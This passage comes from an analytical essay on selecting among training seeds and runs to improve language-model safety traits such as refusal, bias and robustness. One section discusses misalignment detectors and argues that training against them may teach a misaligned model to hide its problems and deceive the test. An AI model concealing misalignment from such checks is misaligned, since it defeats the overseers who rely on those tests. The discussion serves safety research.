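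expected gain = *c*(*n*) × σ(observed) × σ²(run)/σ²(observed) = *c*(*n*) × σ²(run)/σ(observed)

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of a prize bull's advantage will appear in its calves.

In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, a single model's failure rate on harmful requests typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. Within a recipe, the pretraining run accounted for 32/(32 + 19), or 63 percent, of the variance, and the post-training seed accounted for the rest. The run effect has a variance of 0.63 × 3.44² = 7.4 and a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The gain from choosing the best-behaved of three runs is 0.85 × 7.4/3.44, or about 1.8 points.

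The post-training seed counts as noise here because the developer enlarges the base model, so any gain from a lucky post-training seed doesn't carry over. The second-to-last column shows the remaining gain if half of it survives enlargement, and the last column shows what remains if half of that then survives later post-training.

| Runs to choose from | Apparent lead of the best | Expected gain | Half survives growth | Half of that survives post-training |
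|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These figures are only an illustration. They mix two scales, because the variance shares come from rates corrected for the judge's errors and the 3.44 points come from uncorrected rates. The two halves are invented. The run effect had already survived one round of post-training when Chang and colleagues measured it, so the last column applies to post-training that differs from theirs, for example by including reinforcement learning.

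Even the full 3.3-point gain would be modest, lowering the average failure rate from 52.8 to 49.5 percent on the uncorrected scale. A 0.8-point gain would be hard to notice, because the post-training seed alone moves a model's average by about 2.1 points.

Measuring the base models more accurately raises the gain with less compute than training more of them. If the developer post-trains each of ten base models four times and averages the results, the gain rises from 3.3 to 3.9 points. Reaching 3.9 points with one post-training each would take about 18 base models. For models of this size, the extra post-training takes about 900 GPU-hours, and adding eight more base models would take about 6,200.

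### Ten thousand seeds

In the best-known search for lucky seeds, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small image classifier with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, with a mean of 90.02 percent and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard noted that computer vision researchers would widely consider the gap between the best and worst seeds significant. Training 500 seeds for longer did not narrow the spread. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, the gap was still about half a point, even though all the runs for a given network started from the same pretrained weights.

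The best of Picard's 10,000 seeds did no better than chance would predict. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 90.9 percent here. Picard nevertheless concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested that conclusion by training a similar network 60,000 times and splitting the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points on the whole test set, but Jordan estimated that it would be 0.033 on an unlimited supply of such images. By the formula above, the best of ten runs would appear 0.23 points better than average but would really be 0.01 points better.

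Jordan also found cases in which runs that scored well kept their advantage. When fine-tuning was unstable, as it was for the larger version of BERT, most of the variation was real (2.08 of 2.24 points). The real spread between ImageNet classifiers also rose from 0.034 points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches, which were unlike their training data. Jordan did not know why the spread was larger on sketches.

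Refusal seems closer to these exceptions. Two of Chang and colleagues' runs typically differed by about 21 points on a single request. If those differences were independent across requests, they would nearly cancel, and the runs' averages over 3,212 requests would differ by only about 0.4 points. Many of the requests share a template, so the differences aren't fully independent, but even with 91 independent requests the averages would differ by only 2.2 points. The run effect has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which alone makes two runs differ by about 3.8 points. So some runs are probably more prone to fail in general, including on new requests of the same kind.

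### Reasons to choose among runs

Other properties of a network can vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks from different random seeds to read handwritten digits, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no sufficiently small change to the pixels could alter a network's answer. This succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds.

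Le and Cao's results on digits suggest that picking the most robust seed might work, though they doubt it would. Scores on two halves of the images correlated at 0.966 or more, so a seed's advantage carried over to new images. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.47 for all 100 images, so about half of a seed's lead would be luck. These correlations are rough because they come from only ten seeds. The variation in robustness shows only that seeds with similar accuracy could also vary this much in honesty.

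Training small candidates can also take little compute. Suppose a developer wants a model with 7 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, and starts from candidates a quarter of that size. Training one candidate on 20 billion tokens takes (1.75 × 20)/(7 × 300), or 1.7 percent, of the large model's compute, so nine extra candidates add 15 percent. That is less than the compute saved by growing a model in the largest stacking experiment. But choosing after only 20 billion tokens may be unreliable. Training on all 300 billion would take 25 percent of the large model's compute per candidate and leave the enlarged model slower to learn.

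Choosing among runs also protects against rare bad ones, which the formula for normal distributions does not account for. Suppose one run in 20 is 20 points worse than the others, which are all alike. Avoiding the bad runs improves the average by only one point. But a developer who trains a single model has a 5 percent chance of getting a bad one, while a developer who trains three and can recognize a bad one ends up with one only if all three are bad, about once in 8,000 attempts. For a dangerous trait, this protection may be worth much more than a slightly better average. The developer needs a trait test only if the bad runs look normal otherwise, unlike the two failed PolyPythias runs, which could be identified from their loss.

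There is a further argument for using a test to choose models instead of to train them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, supposes that 10 percent of training attempts produce an aligned model. An aligned model passes a certain test 90 percent of the time and a misaligned one 10 percent of the time. If the developer discards every model that fails, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

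(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

Training a model to pass the test may only teach a misaligned model to hide the problem, which would leave the chance that the model is aligned near 10 percent. Discarding models that fail takes 5.6 attempts on average in this example, and it also requires a good test and enough aligned models. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

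The calculation treats the attempts as independent. A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that they share data, methods and people, so each failure makes the next one more likely. The objection is even stronger for runs that differ only in their seed. If a recipe almost always produces deceptive models, a new seed is unlikely to help.

The reply also suggests discarding models early in training, when they are still too weak to fool the test. That could help against deliberate deception, but for ordinary traits the run that scores best early may not stay the best, since the ranking of runs on social bias kept changing during training.

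### Reasons not to rely on it

A developer rarely cares about just one trait, and the best run on one trait is usually not the best on another. If two traits correlate at 0.25 across runs, the best of ten runs on the first is also the best on the second only 18 percent of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.78 for the same run to be best on both half the time.

Correlations between traits may well be low. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine safety benchmarks, covering sycophancy, bias, calibration and other properties, and many hardly correlate with each other. Three jailbreak tests do correlate with each other, but they measure much the same thing. Correlations between traits could be different across runs of one recipe.

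If two traits are unrelated, choosing a run for one leaves the other at its average. Choosing on the average of several traits spreads the gain among them. With four unrelated traits that vary equally, each improves by half as much as it would if chosen for alone, so a gain of 3.3 points becomes 1.7. When traits conflict, choosing a run that is better on one makes another worse. For example, the run that refuses harmful requests most often may also refuse harmless ones most often.

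Yahia and colleagues doubt that choosing a seed can reliably reduce social bias, partly because the seeds that scored closest to neutral on CrowS-Pairs were not the ones that scored closest to neutral on StereoSet. The eight healthy runs had a standard deviation of 0.73 points on CrowS-Pairs, so by the formula, the least biased would look about one point better than average. But chance alone could produce that spread, in which case the true gain is close to zero.

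Choosing a run by its test score also makes that score less trustworthy. In the refusal example, the best of ten base models looks 5.3 points better than average, but only 3.3 of those points come from the base model itself. A developer who reports the winning score as the expected result for the enlarged model will be too optimistic, even without cheating.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies can test many variants in private and publish only the best, which inflates their rank. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 this way before one release. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would still look two standard errors better than average. Correlated errors would shrink that lead, because an error shared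 by all the variants can't put one of them ahead. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adjusts leaderboard scores for this kind of luck and places 13 models together in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

The developer can get an unbiased estimate of the best run's behavior by choosing the run on one set of prompts and measuring it on another. But each further round of choosing needs new prompts, and good tests of honesty or deception are hard to write.

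The comparison will also be biased if testers search for attacks on one candidate and then try them on the others, because the others will look safer than they are. Chang and colleagues also ranked their 91 attack templates (ways of presenting a harmful request) by effectiveness. The same template was the most effective on both models in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs of the same recipe, compared with 67 percent of pairs post-trained separately from the same run. Every candidate therefore needs its own search, which may cost more than training it.

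### Changing the data instead

The same ten training runs could go toward comparing ten data recipes. In Chang and colleagues' models, the recipes' average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If a developer trains one model on each of ten recipes and picks the best, the expected gain from the recipe is

1.54 × 3.5²/√(3.5² + 3.44²) = 3.8 points.

That is only slightly more than the 3.3 points from choosing among ten seeds. But the developer can keep the recipe's gain by training the large model from scratch on the winning data, as long as the recipe has the same effect at the larger size. If the developer enlarges the winning model instead, the gain also includes that model's run effect and totals about 6.2 points before any losses.

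Adding training data written to improve a model's behavior can help much more than choosing the best-behaved run. The documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added reduced misaligned choices by at least 22 points after post-training. If misaligned choices varied between runs as much as refusals did, a run would have to be eight standard deviations better than average to match that, and no developer could train enough runs to find one.

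Ordinary filtering has less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues report that keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit posts made gender scores more neutral on both bias tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Each recipe had only one run, so some of this may be chance.

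Changing the data can also make a model less capable, whereas choosing a seed sacrifices little ability because runs of one recipe are usually similarly capable. But the developer learns little from a failed seed about how to train the next model. According to the reply on the Alignment Forum, the best use of repeated attempts is to find out which training ideas are bad. Comparing recipes does this if the developer trains enough runs of each to tell a bad recipe from an unlucky run.
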